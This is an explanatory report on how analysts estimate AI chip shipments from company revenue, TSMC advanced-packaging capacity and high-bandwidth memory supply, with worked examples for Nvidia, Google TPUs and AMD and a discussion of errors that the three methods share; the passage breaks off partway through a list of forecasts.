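# Shared assumptions in revenue-, packaging- and memory-based estimates of AI chip shipments

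## Why are AI chips counted indirectly, and what are the three ways to do it?

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models. The American company Nvidia sells the most, and Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei also design their own. The number of these chips and the countries they are in largely determine how much AI a company or state can train and run. Most makers do not publish the number, so analysts estimate it from one of three things: the revenue the makers report, the capacity of the plants that assemble the chips, or the output of the special memory that goes into them. Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of such estimates, warns in its launch note, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, that public data on AI hardware can be fragmented and incomplete.

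### What is in a package

The word "chip" can mean either a die or a package. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, the round disc on which a factory prints circuits. A package is the finished device, which may hold several dies. Chip counts are normally counts of packages, and "chip" here means a package unless the word "die" appears.

The package holds logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the data and feed it to the logic. Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia explains that each HBM stack is a pile of memory dies and must sit right beside the logic because thousands of very fine wires connect the two. These wires run through the interposer, usually a passive slab of silicon with dense copper routing, on which both the logic and the memory rest. A single logic die cannot grow much beyond 850 square millimetres, so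 designers add computing power by placing several dies side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which first shipped in late 2024, joins two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks.

The order in which chips are made matters for counting them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its dataset on chip components gives rough times for each step. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips, first makes the logic wafers. Testing and cutting them takes one to four weeks. The good dies then go to advanced packaging, which for nearly all high-end accelerators is TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) process. It joins the dies and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on an interposer, with several packages to a wafer. Packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight more weeks. The memory must be available before packaging starts, and if a package fails, the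 dies and memory already attached to it are scrapped.

Every finished chip has therefore used part of a packaging wafer and a known amount of memory, and it brings in revenue when sold. An analyst can work backwards from any of these three. Logic wafers are a poor fourth starting point because so many other products need them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took about 90 percent of the world's HBM by value in 2025 and about 87 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, but only about 10 percent of its advanced logic capacity. An analyst starting from total logic output would first have to subtract the other 90 percent, and a 5 percent error in that amount would change the remainder by 45 percent.

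### Who publishes a number, and a number of what

Companies routinely report revenue. Nvidia, for example, reported $107.6 billion from its Data Center division for the quarter ending October 25, 2026. Companies disclose unit counts irregularly, often in an executive's remarks, and these figures do not all measure the same thing. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales dataset collects the main unit counts.

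| Company | Unit disclosure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 4 million Hopper (the generation before Blackwell) and "6 million" Blackwell through October 2025, outside China | Chips shipped, but dies in the Blackwell figure |
| Amazon | 1.4 million Trainium2, February 2026 | Chips "landed" |
| Cambricon (China) | 127,673 made and 117,436 sold in 2025 | All its products, including small embedded chips |
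| Meta | "Hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips, March 2026 | Chips deployed |
| Google | None for its TPU chips | |

AMD's shipments are even harder to estimate because in most quarters the company does not report AI chip revenue separately from server processor revenue. For Huawei, Epoch AI has to rely on other analysts' estimates.

When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the figure of "6 million", he was counting the two dies in each Blackwell package separately, so the number of packages was 3 million. Nvidia has also changed its counting convention in product names. The server rack it announced in March 2025 as the Vera Rubin NVL144, after its 144 GPU dies, had become the NVL72 by January 2026, after its 72 packages. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) quotes an Nvidia director, Dion Harris, who explained that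 the company was staying consistent with how it had talked about Blackwell. Mixing the two conventions in one spreadsheet causes an error of a factor of two. That is larger than most of the acknowledged uncertainty in the field, since the 90 percent intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* mostly extend from the central estimate by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

The other ambiguity is when to count a chip. Cambricon made about 10,000 more units in 2025 than it sold, and Nvidia's gap has been far larger. According to a Reuters report that Epoch AI uses, Nvidia held around 700,000 finished H200s (a late Hopper model) at the end of 2025, probably meant for Chinese customers once exports were approved. Earlier that year, new US export restrictions had left Nvidia with stocks of the H20, a cut-down model for China, that it could not sell. Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory,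 which Epoch converts to between 600,000 and 700,000 chips. All of these chips had used packaging capacity and memory, but none had produced any revenue by those dates. Revenue-based and memory-based counts can therefore differ by hundreds of thousands of chips even if both are correct.

Chips are installed later still, and Amazon's word "landed" could mean either delivered or running. On Amazon's October 2026 earnings call, chief executive Andy Jassy said the company installs an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds (reported in Chinese by 鲍, 2026, in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). That is roughly 6,200 a day, or more than half a million a quarter. This figure covers installations and does not separate Amazon's own chips from those it buys. Epoch AI instead tries to count chips that have reached the customer and are ready to install, whether or not anyone has switched them on.

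### Why governments want totals

Some of the demand for these estimates comes from export controls. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that US policy on licensing H200 sales to China requires a showing that the exports will not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers. Testing that condition requires an estimate of how many chips the available packaging and memory will support.

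Governments also want to know how many chips a rival can make. For 2025, the US Commerce Department put Huawei's output of Ascend AI chips at 200,000, while Epoch AI estimated about 800,000. The official figure may cover only chips made entirely within China's supply chain, which would explain much of the gap. Still, a fourfold difference is large enough to support opposite conclusions about whether the controls are working. For 2026, Epoch AI expects 1.5 million chips from Huawei and 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips would have less than 4 percent of the total computing power of Nvidia's.

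The most demanding use of chip counts is in proposed international agreements on AI. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argued that inspectors should follow chips through the supply chain rather than rely on finding secret data centers, because developers may soon be able to spread one training run over many sites, a covert site may be hard to spot, and the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. A year later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of superintelligence, published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing AI chips, track new production, and monitor any cluster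 with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. To check that owners have declared everything, authorities would obtain several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server manufacturers, and compare them with the declared clusters.

The same check could also start from a production total. Subtracting the chips declared, unsold or destroyed from the chips made gives the number unaccounted for. But the totals are imprecise. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips in 2025, so a 10 percent error would be 450,000 chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster equal to 100,000 H100s could reach the draft's training limit in under three hours. Outside estimates could expose diversion on a very large scale, but they could not rule out a hidden cluster. For that, an agreement would need the sales records themselves. A world total also does not show where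 the chips went. The same draft estimates that 100,000 to 1 million H100s have already been smuggled into China.

### The three routes

In outline, the three ways of inferring a chip count are these:

- **Revenue:** chips sold = revenue ÷ average selling price
- **Packaging:** chips made = packaging wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield
- **Memory:** chips made = memory supply × packaging yield ÷ memory per chip

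The average selling price is the seller's revenue per chip, averaged over customers and versions. Analysts estimate it from press reports, other analysts' work and occasional remarks by executives. Packages per wafer is the number of interposers of a given size that fit on one packaging wafer. Packaging yield is the fraction of packages that still work after assembly. The memory formula includes it because the HBM in a failed package is lost too.

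Suppose a company sells only one AI chip model, which costs $30,000 and contains 192 gigabytes of HBM. Revenue of $3 billion implies 100,000 chips. If 15 packages fit on a wafer and the yield is 96 percent, 7,000 packaging wafers give 100,800 chips. At the same yield, a memory supply of 20 million gigabytes gives 100,000. In practice, the inputs are harder to obtain. TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, so analysts use figures from the trade press, and memory makers do not consistently report HBM sales separately.

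Companies also sell several chip models at once, so an analyst using any of the three methods first needs to estimate the product mix, which is how sales or output divide among the models. Models differ in price, interposer size and memory. For example, the H100 carries 80 gigabytes of HBM and the B300, a later Blackwell model, carries 288, so the same memory supply makes 3.6 times as many H100s as B300s.

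Die yield, as distinct from packaging yield, is the fraction of logic dies on a wafer that work. It falls steeply as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives a typical range of 50 to 85 percent at advanced nodes, compared with 95 to 99 percent for packaging in the mature version of CoWoS. None of the three formulas includes die yield, since faulty dies should be discarded before packaging. Analysts do need it when they have no market price and estimate one from production costs, as Epoch AI does for Google's chips.

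Similar answers from the three routes may not confirm one another, because the routes can share an error. If a kitchen clock is ten minutes slow and someone sets the bedroom and oven clocks by it, those two clocks will agree but both will be wrong. The ten minutes are a shared error, the part that moves several readings in the same direction. If the bedroom clock then loses another minute because its battery is weak, that minute is a route-specific error. Comparing the bedroom and oven clocks will reveal the one-minute error but not the ten-minute error they share.

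The packaging and memory counts can share an error in the assumed packaging yield. If the true yield in the invented case were 90 percent instead of 96 percent, both counts would be about 7 percent too high, but they would still agree to within 1 percent.

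## How does revenue become a chip count?

A revenue-based estimate requires Nvidia's revenue from AI chips alone and the average price of those chips. Nvidia publishes neither figure. Its accounts combine chips with other products, and it negotiates prices privately. Epoch AI derives a chip count from the accounts in four steps and has published its code.

### From the accounts to the chips

Epoch AI starts from the computing revenue of Nvidia's Data Center division, which has made up 80 to 85 percent of the division's revenue in recent years. It mostly ignores the rest, which comes from networking equipment such as the cables and switches that connect chips to one another.

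Compute revenue still includes some software and rented cloud computing. These earned Nvidia about $2 billion in 2024, out of roughly $100 billion in compute revenue. Epoch therefore treats 95 to 99 percent of compute revenue as hardware.

Next, Epoch divides the hardware revenue among chip models. This takes more judgment, because Nvidia does not consistently report sales by model. When discussing quarterly results, its executives put Blackwell revenue at $11 billion for the quarter ending in January 2025 and at nearly 70 percent of data-center compute revenue a quarter later. By the quarter ending in October 2025, the B300 made up two-thirds of Blackwell. Epoch fills the gaps between these remarks with its own estimates and simplifies where it has no information. It groups the H200 with the H100 and sets sales of the L40, a lower-grade data-center chip, to zero, so any L40 revenue is counted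 in the H100 total.

Epoch then divides each model's revenue by a range of prices for that model, which gives a range of chip counts. Nvidia's fiscal quarters end about a month into calendar quarters, so Epoch spreads the chips over calendar quarters as if Nvidia had sold them at a constant rate.

### One quarter in numbers

Nvidia's quarter that ended in October 2025 is recent and has a full breakdown. According to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*, the Data Center division took in $51.21 billion, of which $43.03 billion was compute. If 97 percent of compute revenue came from hardware, hardware revenue was $41.7 billion.

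Epoch AI's published unit figures for October 2025 imply that about 5 percent of the revenue came from Hopper chips (the H100 and H200), so this calculation assumes that the other 95 percent came from Blackwell. It assigns two-thirds of the Blackwell revenue to the B300 and the rest to the B200. The prices are Epoch's single figures for the two Blackwell chips and the middle of its 2025 range for Hopper.

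| Chip | Revenue | Price | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $26.4 billion | $43,000 | 615,000 |
| B200 | $13.2 billion | $37,000 | 357,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $2.1 billion | $25,600 | 82,000 |
| Total | $41.7 billion | $39,600 on average | 1,054,000 |

Epoch's own total for July to September 2025, a slightly earlier period, is 1.03 million. Because the inputs are nearly the same, the match shows only that the arithmetic follows Epoch's method.

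Raising every price by 10 percent lowers the count by 9 percent, to 958,000, while lowering every price by 10 percent raises it by 11 percent, to 1,171,000. The changes are unequal because the count is revenue divided by price. Raising only the B300 price by 10 percent lowers the total by about 56,000 chips, or 5 percent.

Errors in the earlier steps affect the total less in this quarter. Varying the hardware share across Epoch's range of 95 to 99 percent changes the total by about 4 percent. The total can also be nearly right when the counts for individual models are wrong. If the B300 brought in half of Blackwell revenue instead of two-thirds, the total would rise by only about 2 percent, because the B300 and B200 have similar prices. But the B300 count would fall by a quarter and the B200 count would rise by half.

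Assigning revenue to the wrong chip distorts the total more when a company sells cheap and expensive chips at the same time, as Nvidia did in 2024 with the H20 and the H100. At Epoch's middle prices for that year, $1 billion buys about 35,000 H100s or 82,000 H20s. Assigning that $1 billion to the wrong chip either more than doubles the resulting chip count or cuts it by more than half.

Nvidia has since become much larger and somewhat harder to analyse. Its total revenue for the quarter ending in October 2026 was $115.8 billion, about twice the figure for a year earlier. The company had just begun shipping Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, but Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, noted that Nvidia gave neither a shipment count nor an average system price. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20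 billion*, reported $20 billion in revenue from the new platform. That would mean 400,000 chips at an invented price of $50,000 each, or about 286,000 at $70,000.

Nvidia also now divides Data Center revenue by type of customer, and has restated earlier quarters to match. In the October 2026 quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), $60.1 billion came from "hyperscale" customers, meaning public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and $47.5 billion came from all other customers. Neither figure separates computing from networking. When Nvidia introduced the new categories in May 2026, it still gave the old split alongside them, with $60.4 billion for compute and $14.8 billion for networking. If compute kept that 80 percent share, it brought in about $86 billion in the October quarter. Using this figure adds another estimated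 input to the chip count.

### The price of a chip and the revenue per chip

The correct number to divide by is Nvidia's compute revenue per chip shipped. This can be higher than the price of the chip alone, because Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, and that revenue also covers the servers' other parts.

Epoch AI cites one itemised estimate for the H100 in which an eight-chip server sold for about 38 percent more than the chips alone. Dividing server revenue by the price of a bare chip could therefore overcount chips by up to 38 percent. The average error should be much smaller, because companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the servers. One 2023 article put Nvidia's own servers at about 20 percent of its data-center revenue. With a 38 percent premium on those servers, the extra parts would account for about 5.5 percent of that revenue. Some of those parts are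 networking equipment, which Epoch has already excluded. Epoch sets its price ranges high and wide enough to allow for a server premium instead of subtracting one separately.

Converting revenue to a chip count gets harder with Blackwell, because Nvidia's customers mostly use it in racks. The most common version, the GB200 NVL72, holds 72 B200s, plus 36 of Nvidia's Grace central processors and a lot of networking equipment. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated that a rack cost $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per AI chip. The bank HSBC estimated $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip.

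Dividing by the full rack price would undercount chips, since part of that price goes to Nvidia's networking revenue. Networking made up 18 percent of data-center revenue in a quarter that Epoch examined. Taking 18 percent off the middle of the SemiAnalysis range lowers it from about $46,500 per chip to $38,000. This probably takes off too much, because Nvidia also sells networking equipment outside the racks. But rack makers may buy some of the other parts elsewhere, in which case Nvidia never receives that money. Epoch settles on $35,000 to $40,000, then widens the range to $33,000 to $42,000, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled". For the quarter in the worked example, ignoring networking and dividing by $46,500 would have cut the B200 count by 20 percent, from 357,000 to 284,000.

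### Where the prices come from

Epoch's prices do not all rest on the same sort of evidence. Some already depend on memory costs or on somebody else's chip count.

| Chip | Price range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A100, before Hopper | $10,000–15,000 | Press reports and a server's list price |
| H100 and H200, 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | Press and analyst reports, Nvidia's revenue and unit totals |
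| H20, 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | Press reports, one of them with a unit estimate |
| B200 | $33,000–42,000 | Rack prices, less networking |
| B300 | $38,000–49,000 | B200 price plus 10–20 percent, from rack prices and memory cost |
| Google TPU v7 | $9,800–14,700 | Production cost plus the supplier's margin |

H100 prices are the best documented. SemiAnalysis estimated in May 2023 that the eight chips in an Nvidia server cost $195,000, or about $24,000 each. In September 2024 the *Financial Times* quoted the same firm's figure of $20,000 to $23,000, after recent price cuts. CNBC had reported that analysts generally put the price at $25,000 to $40,000, but without distinguishing between chips and servers. Most of these figures are analysts' estimates repeated by journalists, and few come directly from a buyer. Several come from one firm, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent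 reports would be.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang put the revenue from the 4 million Hopper chips he disclosed at $100 billion. Both figures are round, and they imply an average of $25,000 per chip. Epoch's range for 2024, $25,000 to $32,000, is higher than many of the reports from that year because Epoch raised it to allow for server revenue and Huang's unit total.

A later correction tied the price more closely to that total. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that a code error had made Nvidia's 2024 and 2025 prices higher than intended. With the error fixed, the estimate of H100s and H200s exceeded the number Nvidia had apparently disclosed, so Epoch raised its price assumptions slightly and ended up with almost the same count as before. This was a reasonable use of good evidence, but the Hopper price now partly reflects Nvidia's own unit count, so the estimate cannot independently confirm that count.

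**Prices built from cost.** For the B200, Epoch AI also tried working upwards from a bill of materials, an itemised estimate of what one chip costs to make. The total was about $6,400. To turn a cost into a price, one needs the gross margin, which is the share of the price left after production costs:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

The B200 would sell for $25,600 at a 75 percent margin and $32,000 at an 80 percent margin. Allowing for uncertainty in the cost widens the range to $22,800 to $36,500. Epoch considers this method less credible than financial reporting, and most of the price range it uses for the B200 is higher. Part of the difference is probably because revenue from a GB200 system also pays for the Grace processor and other parts.

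The margin is the weak point. At 75 percent the price is four times the cost, and at 80 percent it is five times, so a rise of five percentage points in the margin raises the estimated price by a quarter. Outsiders also know only Nvidia's overall margin, not the margin on each chip, and the overall margin changes. According to secwatch.observer, Nvidia forecast a margin of 71 to 72 percent for the quarter after October 2026, down from 74.8 percent. At 71.5 percent the price is about 3.5 times the cost. An analyst who kept using 75 percent would estimate a price about 14 percent too high and count about 12 percent too few chips.

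Epoch AI uses the same formula to estimate how much extra memory adds to a chip's price. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM and the H100 has 80. Epoch assumes HBM costs $10 to $20 per gigabyte, which makes the H200 about $1,000 more expensive to produce. At a 75 percent margin, this adds about $4,000 to the selling price. The B300 has roughly 100 gigabytes more than the B200, which at $15 per gigabyte adds $1,500 to the cost and $6,000 to the price.

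The revenue-based count therefore depends partly on an assumed memory price. If HBM cost $20 per gigabyte, the same reasoning would add $8,000 to the B200's $37,000 price, so the B300 would cost $45,000 instead of $43,000 and the count would fall by about 4 percent. Rack prices also support a B300 premium of about the size that Epoch uses, though the comparisons are not very precise. HSBC's estimate for a GB300 rack was about 15 percent above its estimate for a GB200 rack. Apple reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million for each GB300 rack, 10 to 20 percent more than SemiAnalysis's price for smaller buyers of the GB200.

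Prices may soon change again. Shilov reported in November 2026 that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for the fiscal year that begins in early 2027. If Nvidia charges more for the same chips, anyone still using the 2025 price ranges will overestimate the number of chips.

Epoch's evidence for the H20 includes a February 2025 Reuters report in which analysts estimated that Nvidia had shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024, for more than $12 billion. Those figures imply a price of about $12,000 per chip. Dividing $12 billion of H20 revenue by that price gives 1 million chips, whatever the true number was, because the price was calculated from the 1 million estimate.

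Epoch AI had other evidence for the price. Reuters had reported prices of $12,000 to $15,000 per card a year earlier, and the technology site TechPowerUp reported $12,000 in July 2024. Epoch also estimated the revenue, using China's share of Nvidia's sales. The units in Epoch's table for 2024 add up to about 963,000, close to the 1 million in the Reuters report, but this agreement is weaker evidence because the Reuters figure influenced the choice of price.

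### Google's chips: a revenue estimate made from production costs

Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) have no ordinary market price, because until recently Google kept them for its own data centers. Google does the high-level design and buys the chips from Broadcom, a chip company that does the detailed design and places the orders with TSMC. Epoch AI therefore estimates how much Google pays Broadcom in total and per chip.

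Broadcom reports its revenue from AI semiconductors, which include networking products as well as custom AI chips. Its executives have said that custom chips make up about 65 to 70 percent of this revenue. The total was $12.2 billion in fiscal 2024, so custom chips brought in about $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Besides Google, the main customer that year was Meta, which reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom. Meta disclosed this only because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, is on Meta's board. Subtracting Meta's spending leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion from Google.

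For 2025, Epoch had no such disclosure to subtract. Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue was almost exactly $20 billion. If custom chips made up 65 percent of that, they brought in $13 billion. Extrapolating from estimates of Google's share suggests that Google accounted for about 90 percent of the custom chip revenue, or $12 billion. As a check, Epoch assumed that Google's spending on TPUs had grown in line with its total capital spending, which gave $12 billion to $13 billion. That assumption could easily be wrong, since Google could have shifted its spending towards buildings or networking. Other analysts' estimates ranged from $11 billion to $13 billion.

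**The price.** Epoch builds the cost of each TPU from four parts:

- The logic die. Its cost depends on the price of a wafer, the size of the die and the die yield.
- The memory. This is the number of gigabytes times the price of that generation of HBM.
- Advanced packaging. Epoch estimates this from TSMC's packaging revenue and from reports of who gets its CoWoS capacity.
- Everything else, including power delivery, the circuit board, and assembly and testing of the module.

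It then adds Broadcom's margin with the formula it used for the B200. For a hypothetical chip, a wafer costs $18,000 and holds 60 dies, of which 75 percent work, so each good die costs $400. With 96 gigabytes of memory at $15 per gigabyte, $400 for packaging and $260 for everything else, the chip costs $2,500 to make. At a 60 percent margin, it sells for $6,250. The table shows how changing one input at a time affects the chip count.

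| Change | Cost to make | Price | Chips per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,500 | $6,250 | 160,000 |
| Die yield of 50 percent | $2,700 | $6,750 | 148,000 |
| Memory at $20 per gigabyte | $2,980 | $7,450 | 134,000 |
| Packaging at $800 | $2,900 | $7,250 | 138,000 |
| Margin of 50 percent | $2,500 | $5,000 | 200,000 |

A larger die also costs more, since fewer fit on a wafer and the yield is lower. So even a revenue-based estimate of the number of TPUs will be wrong if it uses the wrong die yield, die size, memory prices or packaging costs.

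The margin again has the largest effect, and the evidence for its value is thin. Epoch AI uses about 60 percent, with a plausible range of 50 to 65 percent. Google pays twice the production cost at a 50 percent margin and almost 2.9 times at 65 percent. Tan said in early 2024 that custom chips could earn margins similar to Broadcom's overall margin, then about 75 percent. In 2025, Broadcom consistently said that margins on custom chips were lower than its overall margin. UBS estimated 55 percent.

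The formula also treats the margin as fixed when costs change, which may not match the contracts. If die yield improves, Broadcom could keep the savings and charge Google the same price. Tan's comments on the first-quarter 2026 earnings call are a hint of this. He rejected a suggestion that margins on these chips had fallen to 45 to 50 percent, and said that yields and costs had improved. An analyst who lowers the production cost to reflect better yields but keeps the same margin could estimate too low a price and too high a chip count.

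These are Epoch's results for the more recent TPUs:

| TPU | Cost to make | Price to Google | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 |
| v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 |

One semiconductor research firm's prices for the v5e, v5p and v6e are close to Epoch's. If that firm also worked from public wafer and memory prices, some of the agreement comes from the shared inputs. For the v7, the firm estimated $8,000, while The Information reported $12,000 and another analyst estimated $13,000, so Epoch's figure looks more likely. If the $8,000 estimate is right, the same spending would buy 50 percent more v7s than at $12,000.

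The last step is to divide Google's spending among TPU versions, for which Epoch relies heavily on conversations with experts. The experts said that TPU production tends to switch quickly from one version to the next, whereas Nvidia's generations overlap for several quarters. The timing of each switch affects the chip count because $1 billion buys about 244,000 v6e chips but only 83,000 v7s.

Epoch AI's revisions suggest how much the mix can change the results. In January 2026, Epoch changed the dates of several of the switches after feedback from experts, and slightly lowered the top of its margin range. The estimated number of TPUs rose by about 5 percent, but their estimated total computing power rose by 36 percent because more of them were now counted as advanced models.

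Epoch AI combines these uncertainties in a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each input from its range, calculates a count, and repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90 percent of results form the interval. For July to September 2025, the interval is 24,000 to 78,000 TPU v7s, so the top is more than three times the bottom. For the B300 in the same quarter, it is 461,000 to 638,000. The v7's interval is proportionally wider partly because the chip was just entering production, but also because the B300 estimate starts from revenue that Nvidia reports directly.

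### AMD: revenue that includes other processors

Before applying a price to AMD's revenue, an analyst has the difficult task of separating the revenue of Instinct, the company's line of AI chips, from that of its server processors. Epoch AI relies on two AMD statements, that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024 and that revenue from its MI300 chips passed $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. Epoch interpolates most of the other quarters.

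The result can be very uncertain. For the second quarter of 2025, when new export controls and weak demand had reduced AMD's AI sales, Epoch put Instinct at 25 to 40 percent of $3.24 billion, or $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion. The highest revenue estimate is therefore about 60 percent above the lowest. Prices add to the uncertainty. Epoch's price range for the MI325X, one of the models on sale at the time, is $10,000 to $20,000, with the low end reflecting discounts for the largest cloud companies.

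The price of AMD's MI300A also came from a chip count. Epoch divided the cost of El Capitan, an American government supercomputer, by the number of MI300As in it, which gave $6,000 to $7,500 each. This is safer than the H20 calculation because it uses the number of chips in one machine of known size rather than an estimate of how many H20s Nvidia sold in total.

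## How does packaging capacity become a chip count?

To find the number of wafers for the packaging formula, the analyst starts with how many TSMC can put through CoWoS each month and converts this rate into a total for a year or quarter. The analyst then estimates how much of that capacity TSMC used and how much of the used capacity went to one customer.

### Monthly capacity

TSMC does not disclose its monthly CoWoS capacity, but in 2026 it forecast that this capacity would grow by more than 80 percent a year for several years, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS. To turn that growth rate into a wafer count, analysts need a starting level, which they get from the trade press and banks. Epoch AI, drawing on the publications SemiWiki, TrendForce and DigiTimes, puts capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025.

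Even past levels are uncertain. *AI Supply Chain*, a Morgan Stanley research note (Chan, Yen and colleagues, 2026), puts TSMC's capacity at 32,000 at the end of 2024, which is below Epoch's range. Its figure for the end of 2025, 70,000, is in the middle of Epoch's range.

Forecasts of packaging capacity at the end of 2026 have risen by about half. In mid-2025 DIGITIMES projected 88,000 wafers a month because it expected Nvidia's orders to weaken. In November 2025 Morgan Stanley raised its forecast from 100,000 to at least 120,000 to 130,000, according to Deep News' *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast* (2025). The bank reasoned that TSMC had decided to make more 3-nanometre logic wafers and would need more packaging to match. Both capacity forecasts therefore depended partly on expected demand for chips.

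The other figures in the table below come from investors, suppliers and journalists. TrendForce (2024) took the earliest figure from a newspaper. TrendForce (2026) took its June 2026 range from another newspaper, which attributed it to unnamed institutional investors. The figure in 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) came from equipment makers, who cited information from TSMC. The Taiwanese site TechNews reported the bank Mizuho's forecast and was also the source for AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026).

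| Forecast made | TSMC wafers a month by end of 2026 | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 90,000 | *Commercial Times* |
| Mid-2025 | 88,000 | DIGITIMES |
| November 2025 | 120,000–130,000 | Morgan Stanley |
| May 2026 | 120,000 | Morgan Stanley |
| June 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | Institutional investors |
| July 2026 | More than 130,000 | Equipment makers |
| July 2026 | 140,000 | Mizuho |
| September 2026 | 130,000 | TechNews |

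The later figures deserve more weight. Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026), so by the summer TSMC must have ordered most of what it could install by December. However, these figures may not be independent of each other. Banks and reporters may be talking to the same few suppliers, and outsiders can't tell how many original sources there are.

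### From a monthly rate to wafers used

Epoch AI assumes that capacity grows linearly between year-end figures. At the midpoints of its ranges, capacity rose from 37,500 wafers a month to 70,000 during 2025, for an average of 53,750 a month and a total of 645,000 for the year. Multiplying the December figure by 12 would give 840,000, or 30 percent more.

Straight-line growth is also a guess, because capacity may grow in jumps as new plants open. If capacity had stayed flat until the end of March 2025 and then climbed evenly to the same December level, the year's total would have been 596,000 wafers, about 8 percent lower. For 2026, the choice of forecast matters more than the shape of the line. If capacity starts at 70,000 wafers a month and reaches 88,000 by December, the year's total is 948,000 wafers. If it reaches 130,000, the total is 1.2 million, or 27 percent more.

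TSMC may not use all of this capacity, but its executives and suppliers describe a shortage. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reported chief executive C.C. Wei's description of supply in July 2026, and *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) found it still short in September. These reports suggest high utilisation but do not give a percentage.

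Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used 98 percent of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024, 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025, and 83 to 86 percent in the rest of 2025. The remainder could be idle capacity, work for other companies, or error. Epoch calculates these percentages from its own chip sales estimates, which for Nvidia start from revenue. An analyst who used 84 percent as the utilisation rate in a packaging count would therefore make that count depend partly on the revenue-based one.

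A single rate can also mislead because TSMC runs several versions of CoWoS. According to industry reports that Epoch cites, in mid-2025 inventory was building in CoWoS-S, which Hopper uses, while CoWoS-L, which Blackwell uses, remained in short supply. Idle CoWoS-S lines could not simply be used to make more Blackwell chips.

### Capacity outside TSMC

Companies other than TSMC package a growing share of AI chips, so a count that covers only TSMC will miss more chips each year. Chan and colleagues estimate that Amkor, ASE and UMC together could process 6,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 23,000 at the end of 2025, and they expect 50,000 at the end of 2026. DIGITIMES had forecast that "CoWoS-like" processes would make up 28 percent of global capacity in 2026. It also listed SJ Semiconductor, which had orders from Huawei.

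Adding outside capacity can also count the same chip twice. CoWoS has two stages, which different companies can do. The first attaches the dies and memory to the interposer wafer, and the second mounts each cut piece on a substrate, the base that connects it to a circuit board. SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025) reported that TSMC's planned Arizona plant would probably do the first stage and leave the second to Amkor. An analyst who added Amkor's substrate capacity to TSMC's wafers would count those chips twice.

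In Morgan Stanley's figures, packaging capacity outside TSMC is not always full. Straight-line interpolation between the bank's year-end capacity levels gives 438,000 wafers there in 2026, but its customer table assigns only about 275,000. For TSMC, the same interpolation gives 1.14 million wafers, slightly fewer than the roughly 1.17 million assigned. Either TSMC adds capacity early in the year, or the table reflects demand more than production capacity.

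### How analysts divide the wafers among customers

Nvidia takes the largest share of CoWoS capacity. Chan and colleagues estimate its 2025 share at 62 percent of all CoWoS wafers, including those outside TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia takes 58.5 percent of TSMC's capacity, and its separate study of the B200's production cost assumes 63 to 70 percent.

The number of wafers has changed much more than the share. In July 2025, Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to need 595,000 of 1 million wafers in 2026. By May 2026 it expected 875,000 of 1.48 million. Nvidia's share was 59 or 60 percent both times, but its wafer total had risen by 47 percent. Other forecasts fall in between:

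- UBS expected 678,000, according to Zuhair, in *NVIDIA's CoWoS Demand Is Expected to See a Massive Yearly Rise*.
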